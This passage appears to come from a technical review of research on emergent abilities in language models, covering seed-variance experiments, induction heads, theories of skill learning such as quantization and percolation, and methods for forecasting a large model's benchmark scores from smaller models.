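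One team trained a 14-billion-parameter base model to turn a prompt into a plan and then into the text of a published novel. They report that it outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. The team works for a company that develops such models and wrote the 360 test prompts, so others need to repeat the result. The model still had difficulty keeping a whole book consistent.

Evidence about how people receive entire AI-written books comes mostly from the market. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI generation sold fewer copies. Readers may have disliked the prose, but authors who leave such signs may also spend less on editing and promotion. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that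 authors have lost publishing deals or had books withdrawn from sale after being accused of using AI.

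## Small-scale experiments and theories of how skills appear

Repeating a large training run with many random seeds would cost too much, so developers cannot tell how much of a model's score is due to luck. Researchers who work with small models can repeat a run hundreds of times, save copies of the model during training and examine what changed inside it. Several teams have done this to find out whether a model can acquire a particular skill all at once. Others have proposed theories of why the average loss would still fall smoothly if skills appeared this way.

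### One recipe, hundreds of seeds

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers, which a model can add only if it has learned a general method.

At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly, with few runs in between. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually with size, and so did the average score of those runs, apart from a step between two and three layers. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a single size.

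A chart with one run per model size can show a leap where only the odds of success have changed, because each run usually lands near the most common score for its size. If the chance of success is 30% at one size and 70% at the next, there is a 49% chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like an emergent ability. There is also a 9% chance of the reverse, which looks like a skill that gets worse with scale. Zhao and colleagues also tested models on counting from one number up to another. With the same data and settings, scores rose steadily with size for one random seed and jumped for another.

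On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks got wider. Average accuracy among successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success.

These were exact-match scores, which can make steady progress look sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues had argued. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure that changes continuously, and the runs still formed two groups.

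They did find one real threshold in size. No run succeeded at adding the longer numbers until the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and at that size a group of them did. Single-layer models trained to count never managed longer sequences at any width, though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above the threshold, so the size at which a typical run first succeeds overestimates the size that the skill requires.

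To test a real language model, the team took Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, which is chance. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The version with 1.5 billion parameters had no group of runs near zero at the 10% mixture.

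A score near zero on a four-option test means the model did not give valid answers. The split therefore mostly reflected whether a model had relearned the format, and is weak evidence about its knowledge of the subjects. All the runs also shared most of their parameters, so they are only a rough substitute for 80 separate pretraining runs.

In a third experiment, on English grammar, larger models were more consistent but not always more accurate. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, either moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front or moving whichever auxiliary came first. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on such sentences. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they applied the wrong rule every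 time. The seed determined which rule the larger models learned.

### Induction heads

Zhao's experiments compare finished models. Other researchers have followed single models through training and found that some skills appear within a short period. Most of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and draws information mainly from those with high weights, and this set of weights is called its attention pattern.

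The best-known case comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers at Anthropic. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Dursleys" has already appeared in a story, a model with induction heads is more likely to predict "leys" the next time "Durs" appears. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. One records which token came before each position, and the other uses that record to find the match.

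In every model with more than one layer, these heads formed in the same window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. For the large models that was the first 1 or 2% of training. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gained from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. The gain rose from less than 0.15 before the window to about 0.4 after it, then stayed there. Some predictions got worse after the change. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models wrongly expected "Dursley" again and gave "Mrs Potter" a lower probability than before.

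The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong for small models. One-layer transformers cannot combine two heads, and they never improved much. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use the preceding token, one-layer models improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain from context. For the large models, the team had only about 15 saved copies from each run and did no removal experiments, so the evidence is correlational.

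*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also describes small transformers whose loss on a simple labelling task dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues derived that the time induction heads take to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

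This jump happens during training, though, and hardly depends on model size. The gain settled at about 0.4 in models of very different sizes. Induction heads alone therefore cannot explain why GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers when its 13-billion-parameter version could not, since both presumably had them.

### Attention patterns in ten seeds at five sizes

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues followed ten random seeds through training at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved copies from each training run. They tested four skills: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right one of two names to finish a sentence. Each test was a single prompt, and a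 model passed once the right token became its most probable choice.

All ten models with 160 million parameters learned to copy, as did all ten with 410 million, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned the skills earlier on average, though the timing varied a great deal between random seeds. In the plotted runs, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring rule did not create the jump.

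To find what caused a skill to appear, Baherwani and colleagues took the last training checkpoint that lacked the skill and the first that had it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the prompt but made some of its attention heads use the later checkpoint's attention patterns. Changing 16 heads was enough to recover most of the missing performance, although they had picked those heads by testing how much each one helped on the same prompt, which favours a good result. The earlier checkpoint's parameters were unchanged, so it must already have had nearly everything else the skill required.

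Different prompts for the same skill became solvable at different times, even though they relied on many of the same attention heads. A benchmark score averages over hundreds of such prompts, so it could rise gradually even if each prompt became solvable suddenly.

The team then built artificial tasks to find out what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one, the model read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. The model learned the output bits one at a time, each with a sudden drop in loss. With 32 bits, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output bit depended on one input bit or on all of them.

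In the other task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. The model took longer to start improving when rows were longer, and with 512 cells it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the model started improving after about 100 steps at every row length.

These results suggest why larger models learn such skills sooner. Baherwani and colleagues think that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. Adding heads improved learning on both tasks, but adding layers did not always help. On the bits task, a one-layer model succeeded reliably, while models with 8 or 12 layers failed. A network that learns a fixed mixing of positions instead of using attention learned that task about ten times faster than a transformer. Some of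 the thresholds may therefore depend on the transformer design.

### Skills learned in order of use

If models learn skills suddenly, the smoothness of the loss curve needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues offered one in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), based on three assumptions. The first is that models learn in separate pieces, called quanta, and either have a given piece or lack it. The second is that they learn the most useful pieces first. The third is that how often text requires each piece follows a power law, so a few pieces are needed constantly and a great many only rarely.

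Number the skills from most to least used. The share of tokens that depend on skill k is then

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ,

where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall and ζ is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that the loss on a token is b if the model lacks the relevant skill and a if it has it. A model with the first n skills has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + constant × n^−α.

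The sum of the remaining shares shrinks as a power of n, so the loss does too.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the loss is 1 without the skill and 0 with it, and α is 0.35, close to the exponent for model size in the refitted Chinchilla formula.

| Skills learned | Share of tokens that need the last skill learned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.363 |
| 100 | 0.058% | 0.165 |
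| 1,000 | 0.0026% | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.033 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned cuts the average loss to about 45% of what it was, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line consists entirely of jumps, one for each skill. Learning the thousandth skill lowers the average loss by 0.000026, too little to see on a chart, but the loss on text that needs that skill drops from 1 to 0.

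If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters holds ten times the skills, and the loss falls as N^−α, where N is the number of parameters. A model also needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill, and finding enough examples of rare skills takes more text. The exponent for data should therefore be α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than the exponent α for parameters.

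Michaud and colleagues confirmed that the mechanism works on an artificial data set with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The researchers set the subtasks' frequencies by a power law, so some were far more common than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law. The result shows that the theory is consistent, but the researchers had built its assumptions into the data.

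Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence of skills in natural text using the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and grouped those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways, because they reasoned that such tokens probably rely on the same mechanism. Many of the groups made sense, including one whose tokens all continued a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, whereas the researchers expected −1.08 based on the exponent of 0.083 they had measured for the total loss of the Pythia models.

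They estimate the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are consistent. But the theory is about the loss above the irreducible floor. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 may be a better estimate for that loss, and it would imply a slope of −1.35. The measurement is consistent with either slope, so it is only a weak test of the theory.

The prediction for data is less accurate. An exponent of 0.35 for parameters implies 0.26 for data, but the refitted Chinchilla formula has 0.37. Kaplan's data exponent is also higher than predicted. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time to learn the nth skill is proportional to n. This makes the exponents for parameters and steps equal, which is closer to published results, but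 the Domino model fails in other cases.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also treat skills as independent, though some surely depend on others.

### Combinations of skills

Most useful tasks require several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) asked how quickly a model should get better at combining skills as its loss falls. They took the scaling law as given rather than trying to explain it.

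They imagine that every piece of text requires some number of skills, drawn at random from a long list. For example, understanding a sentence about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" takes grammar, to see what "they" might refer to, and knowledge of councils and protests. Their key assumption is that a model's errors on simple multiple-choice questions about a text closely track its reducible loss, so halving the reducible loss would halve the errors.

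A model could in principle concentrate its errors on a few skills and fail those completely. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to show that this concentration is limited. Because each text draws its skills at random, no small set of texts can contain most of the uses of many different skills. The error rate on most skills therefore cannot be far above the average.

The same argument extends to combinations of skills. Suppose that a model fails on 10% of texts and a larger model fails on 5%. If the texts are joined in pairs, the larger model fails on at most 10% of the pairs. Each pair of texts draws on twice as many skills as a single text, and these can be regrouped as random pairs of skills. Any guarantee that held for single skills in the smaller model therefore holds for pairs of skills in the larger one. The arithmetic is similar to that of exact match, where halving the error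 rate per token lets a model produce an answer twice as long with the same chance of success.

Arora and Goyal infer from the original Chinchilla formula that increasing both parameters and data tenfold halves the reducible loss. In their theory, one such increase makes a model competent at pairs of skills, a second at groups of four, and a third at groups of eight. Each increase requires a hundred times the compute, so three require a million times the compute.

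Their example starts from a model trained on 10 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-2, with a list of 10,000 skills. After three tenfold increases, the training text has 10 trillion tokens, but there are 10³² possible groups of eight skills. The model would have to handle most of these groups without having seen their skills together in training. If the assumptions hold, an ordinary drop in loss is therefore enough for a model to do things that appear nowhere in its training text.

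Arora and Goyal's argument predicts gradual improvement rather than a jump, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) gets a different result by assuming that models build advanced skills out of simpler ones. In that theory, a model can do a task only when a chain of links connects all the skills involved, and such connections form abruptly once there are enough links. Whether a theory predicts jumps depends heavily on how it defines a skill.

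The claim about groups of eight is hard to test because nobody has a list of skills to count. Arora and Goyal checked it only informally, by asking chatbots for a few lines of text illustrating several language skills at once. The chatbots did worse when the requested skills included harder ones. The guarantee also covers only text like the training text, and it allows some skills and combinations to fail. The theory starts from the average loss over all text, so it cannot predict how fast a model will improve at mathematics or programming in particular.

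### Percolation

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) borrowed a theory of thresholds from physics. They trained a small GPT-style model on an invented language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A thing's class determined which properties it could have, so a man could walk and a telephone could ring, but a telephone couldn't walk. The training text paired each thing with only 15% of the properties its class allowed, and the model had to work out the rest.

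The model learned in stages. It mastered the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, going from almost no correct sentences to perfect ones. Soon afterwards it improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences with given words. Much later it began to pair things with properties it had never seen them with. It reached 30 to 35% on this last test, where memory alone would have given at most about 20%.

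Lubana and colleagues use "emergence" for this whole pattern, in which a model acquires a general structure and several abilities that depend on it improve together. They describe the last stage as percolation on a graph, where a line joins a thing and a property whenever the text mentions them together. If "man" is linked to "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" is linked to "walk", then a path runs from "lawyer" to "stoic", and the model can infer that lawyers may be stoic. When there are few lines, they form small separate clusters. When the number of lines reaches about the square root of the number of possible pairs, a large connected cluster starts to grow. For one class, with 90 things and 1,800 properties, this threshold is about 400 of the 162,000 possible lines.

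The theory therefore predicts that the delay before the last stage should grow as the square root of the number of properties in the language. When the researchers varied that number, the pairing test matched the prediction. For unscrambling, the delay grew as the power 1.5 instead of 0.5, and closer to 2 when they doubled the number of things, which they cannot explain. The theory thus predicted one transition but not another in the same model, even though the language's inventors understood it completely.

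In percolation, the connected cluster grows steadily from nothing once the number of lines passes the critical point, so the curve bends sharply there but doesn't jump. Du and colleagues found a curve of this shape when they plotted MMLU scores against loss.

### Power laws without separate skills

The loss may fall smoothly for reasons unrelated to skills. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* derives the Chinchilla formula from the network's design and how it learns.

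In this account the reducible loss has three sources. A model has to represent far more concepts than its layers have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere, which causes an error inversely proportional to the width. The layers mostly do similar work and average out each other's errors, which leaves an error inversely proportional to the depth. The third source is unfinished training. The function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities slows learning as the predictions improve, so this error is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time.

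A model's parameter count, N, is roughly proportional to its width squared times its depth. If developers scale width and depth together, each grows as the cube root of N, and the loss has one term in N^(−1/3) and another in D^(−1/3). Both exponents are near Chinchilla's. Under compute-optimal training, the reducible loss then falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so ten times the compute reduces it by 32%, compared with about a third under the refitted formula.

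Liu also fitted the three sources separately to about 200 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. The fitted exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, compared with 1, 1 and one third in the theory. The agreement is good for width and loose for depth, which has a standard error of 0.3. It is much worse for data, because the standard error there is only 0.01. Several quite different curves can fit these runs almost equally well, so a good fit only modestly supports the mechanism.

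This explanation competes with the quantization model. Liu compares a language model in the older picture to a basket that holds a limited number of bricks. Liu instead likens it to a bottle of mixed gases, which holds some of every kind while the valve limits how fast they enter. If Liu is right, the exponents hardly depend on how often each skill is needed in text. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) also does not assume a power law in the data, and derives scaling from the algorithms that a network can represent.

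Liu concludes that additional training steps matter more than new text, provided the text is good and varied. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, however, repeated text made large models worse, which is hard to reconcile with Liu's conclusion.

### From small models to frontier models

Some patterns hold across a wide range of model sizes. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed Meta's OPT models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and found that models of all sizes learned the same things in the same order, and at about the same perplexity. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen's *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared more than 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and three designs. The models all went through the same phases, relying first on how common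 a word is and later on longer and longer sequences of preceding words.

This makes it likely that large models learn basic skills such as copying the way small ones do, but it is weaker evidence about advanced skills. Michaelov and colleagues could explain up to 98% of the variation in word predictions by word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning. An ability such as finding a flaw in a program would account for only a tiny part of the rest.

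Baherwani and colleagues also examined only small models. Even GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest of them, and the researchers say that their findings may not extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Copying a string depends on a few attention patterns, whereas writing a working program depends on many skills that a model may learn at different times. The combined ability should improve more smoothly than the individual skills if partial success counts, but it could appear as suddenly as the last missing skill if the task requires all of them. The experiments also leave out the reinforcement learning used to train recent models.

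Chance probably plays some role in which abilities frontier models acquire, too. In Zhao's experiments, the random seed mattered most at model sizes where success was possible but not yet reliable. If that holds for frontier models, their well-established abilities would reappear in a second training run, but some of those they had only just acquired might not.

### Sudden skills under a smooth loss curve

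Sudden skills are mathematically compatible with a smooth average loss, and researchers have found both in the same runs. Across the 80 retrained copies of Qwen, the ordinary training losses were distributed in a single smooth hump, while the losses on MMLU questions split into clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes a 3.6-million-parameter model that switched from producing fragments to producing whole words with no visible change in its loss curve, though Hong and Hong trained only one model.

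Induction heads are an exception. They help with so many tokens that their formation causes a visible bump in the average loss, the only one Olsson and colleagues found in all of training. Only very widely useful skills cause such a bump, and models learn those skills early. Later skills matter to fewer tokens, so the loss curve should look smoothest in the range where developers most want a warning.

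None of this proves that all learning consists of small jumps. Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on individual tokens against the size of the Pythia models. On some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that many skills contribute to predicting each of the tokens in this larger group. They also concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

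If the quantization model is right, the order in which language models learn skills depends on how often each skill helps predict the training text. Michaud and colleagues point out that one could therefore forecast a future ability by estimating that frequency. Their method for finding skills takes too much computation to use on large models, and they applied it only to a model with 19 million parameters.

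## Predictions of a larger model made from smaller ones

A model's loss may fall smoothly even when it gains a skill suddenly, so developers need another way to predict what a planned model will be able to do. The strictest test of a prediction method is to forecast a large model's result from smaller models, then compare the forecast with the actual result. A few such forecasts have been accurate for models trained with a thousand times more compute than the smaller ones, while others have been badly wrong for models trained with ten times more.

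### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two largely successful forecasts, and one trend that would have misled anyone who extended it. The first forecast was for GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The team trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor:

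L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the irreducible loss. The team made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. In the published chart, GPT-4's loss lies on the fitted curve, but OpenAI did not report the size of the prediction error.

The second forecast was for performance on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python program. The team measured the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, in models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Averaged over a group of problems, the negative logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

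−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k.

The pᴸ calculation gives the same equation if the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four others were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

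Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore covered how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that far smaller models already solved occasionally. It could not have predicted an ability that the small models lacked altogether.

The misleading trend came from Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking given its odds and stakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so judging by the odds and judging by the outcome give the same answers. The test question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad one that won. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, perhaps because they were better at picking up the wrong rule from the examples. GPT-4 reversed the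 trend, so extending the earlier curve would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

### Loss forecasts that outsiders can check

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that OpenAI did not publish the details of its forecasting method. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, has since made a similar forecast of loss with public models. Its Delphi suite, which Mlodozeniec and Frei also used, consists of 81 small training runs and seven large ones held back for testing.

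Marin registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. The run trained a 25-billion-parameter model with 10²³ FLOP, and the forecast was within 0.2%, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description published with one of the models. Marin later registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for another 10²³ FLOP run, of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the run beat the forecast.

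The choice of formula matters a great deal in an extrapolation this long. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on the seven large Delphi runs. The Marin team's own forecast missed the actual loss by 0.018 on average, and a plain Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149. The plain fit's error is larger than the gain expected from ten times the compute, since the refitted Chinchilla formula implies that going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.11.

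### From compute to a benchmark score

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the benchmark accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The researchers first trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using at most 10²² FLOP each. They fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of compute to the loss on the right answers to a benchmark's questions, then an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. They used the line to predict the large model's loss from its compute, and the curve to predict its accuracy from that loss.

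The first step extrapolates to 3,800 times the small models' compute. The second step, which predicts accuracy from loss, extrapolates much less far because Meta also fit that curve to its older Llama 2 models, which were already fairly capable. The largest of those took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, within a factor of 50 of the target model's compute.

The forecast slightly underestimated Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. This is a good result, but the case was fairly easy because GPT-4 had scored 96.3% on the same benchmark a year earlier. Llama 3 was therefore likely to land on the flat top of the curve, where even a sizeable error in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy very little.

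Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, developed a similar two-step method for individual tasks, using a small "ladder" of models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, object that the errors of the two steps compound. They fitted accuracy, Q, directly to compute:

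−log Q = A/C^α.

This is again the form that OpenAI used for HumanEval. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero.

Krajewski's team at Apple fitted the equation to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points but did better on six of the 12 benchmarks, so the results do little to show which form is right. The team fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, so the method works only after a model has begun to do the task.

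### Success too rare for a benchmark to register

A score of zero can hide rare successes, as Schaeffer's arithmetic tests had shown. Hu and colleagues designed a method, PassUntil, to measure them. The model answers the same problem repeatedly until it gets one or two right, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The success rate is the number of right answers divided by the number of attempts.

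Very low success rates are useful because they can reveal a trend. In a hypothetical example, a small model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and each tenfold increase in parameters halves the negative logarithm of the success rate.

| Parameters, relative to the smallest model | Negative logarithm of success rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 5.6% |
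| 1,000 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 49% |

A benchmark of 100 such problems would usually be too small to detect the first two rates, but a researcher could measure them with enough attempts and extend the trend.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each problem because performance improves at different speeds on easy and hard problems. For problems too hard for the small models, they used the loss on the right answer to guide their prediction.

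| Task and model series | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error relative to actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error that the paper highlights is the lowest of these four. The predictions also covered only a small increase in scale. Training text grew in proportion to parameters, so the largest model took only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. Repeated sampling reveals very rare successes, but these results do not show that it can predict performance after a hundredfold increase in scale.

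Some tasks did not follow the power law. Hu and colleagues tested eight puzzles in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five, success rose faster than the power law predicts, and the gap widened as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues proved that if each step of a task follows the scaling law at its own speed, performance on the whole task should improve more slowly than the law predicts, because the hardest steps increasingly limit it. This challenges a common explanation, that sudden improvement occurs because tasks have several steps. They suggest that a model may have several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better, though they had not looked for the mechanisms inside the models.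 If they are right, a trend measured in small models may describe a mechanism that larger models no longer rely on.

PassUntil also does not work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide any tiny improvement.

### Making the task easier for small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found another way to get a signal from models that score at chance on a task. They fine-tuned the models on examples of the task, and scores began to rise at a higher loss than without fine-tuning, which means in weaker models. With more examples, scores began to rise at a still higher loss.

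Like Du and colleagues, they assume a threshold loss, T. Below it, the score rises in a straight line:

score = B + A × max(T − L, 0),

where B is the score at chance and L is the model's pretraining loss. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, m, as

T = k × (log m)ᵃ + c.

Researchers have forecast when a model without fine-tuning will start to improve by fitting a curve to the results of fine-tuned models and extending it back to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt.

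They tested the method by fitting the curve only to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which scored near chance, and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true threshold. The method could predict thresholds at up to 4.3 times the compute of the models used for the fit on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. These limits are somewhat noisy, since one GSM8K forecast failed although another made from weaker models succeeded.

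Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. This is a loose standard because, by the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes about eight times the compute near 10²² FLOP, where the earliest successful MMLU forecast started. The errors were well below 0.1 when the team used all the small-model data, but a forecast that barely passed could be off by a larger factor of compute than the gap it was meant to predict across.

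The Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. After fine-tuning all three sizes, Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has tested this forecast, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reached much further by giving the models hints instead of training them. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, they combined the model's next-token scores with those of a stronger "teacher" model. On GSM8K, the Delphi models score close to zero until 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7%.

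Accuracy rose smoothly with both compute and hints. Leaving out the terms for the lowest and highest possible scores, the fitted equation is

accuracy = σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃),

where H is the amount of help and σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. The two are added together, so a given amount of help is worth a fixed multiple of compute. The researchers fitted the equation to small models at every level of help and then set H to zero.

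The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The equation predicted this score to within three percentage points from models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP or less, at most a thousandth of the compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three hard benchmarks, using hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

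These are the best published forecasts of a score that starts near zero, but they were an easier test than Marin's advance forecast of loss, because the large models already existed and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the equation after plotting the results of all of them. The thousandfold result also depended on a teacher model, Llama 3.1 8B, that was given the solution. Developers can use the method to predict when their own models will manage a task that people or other models can already do, but they need a worked solution to every problem.

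### Other developers' models as data

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, without training any models themselves. They looked for a few underlying quantities that would account for the differences in scores, and found that three explained about 97% of the variation. The first, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80% by itself. The second mainly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third mainly coding.

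Within a model family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the same compute produced different levels of ability in different families. Ruan and colleagues used an S-shaped curve to predict scores on harder tasks from the three abilities.

Ruan's team generally fitted the curves to models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tested them on larger ones. Four of the tasks came from Wei's list of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. When the team plotted dozens of models instead of a handful, the apparent jumps became smooth curves, and the fits often predicted where scores would rise using models that scored only slightly above chance. The team also published its fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions held even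 for the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 450 times the cut-off compute.

The same approach used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents, which have to complete tasks over many rounds of actions. But the researchers needed GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks to place it on the curve, so the model had to exist before they could predict its results on the harder tests. For a model that nobody has trained yet, a developer would first have to forecast its three abilities from compute, which requires earlier models from the same family.

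### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

The loss on right answers usually improves steadily with compute, but multiple-choice accuracy does not. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where this steady improvement is lost, using five model families and 12 benchmarks.

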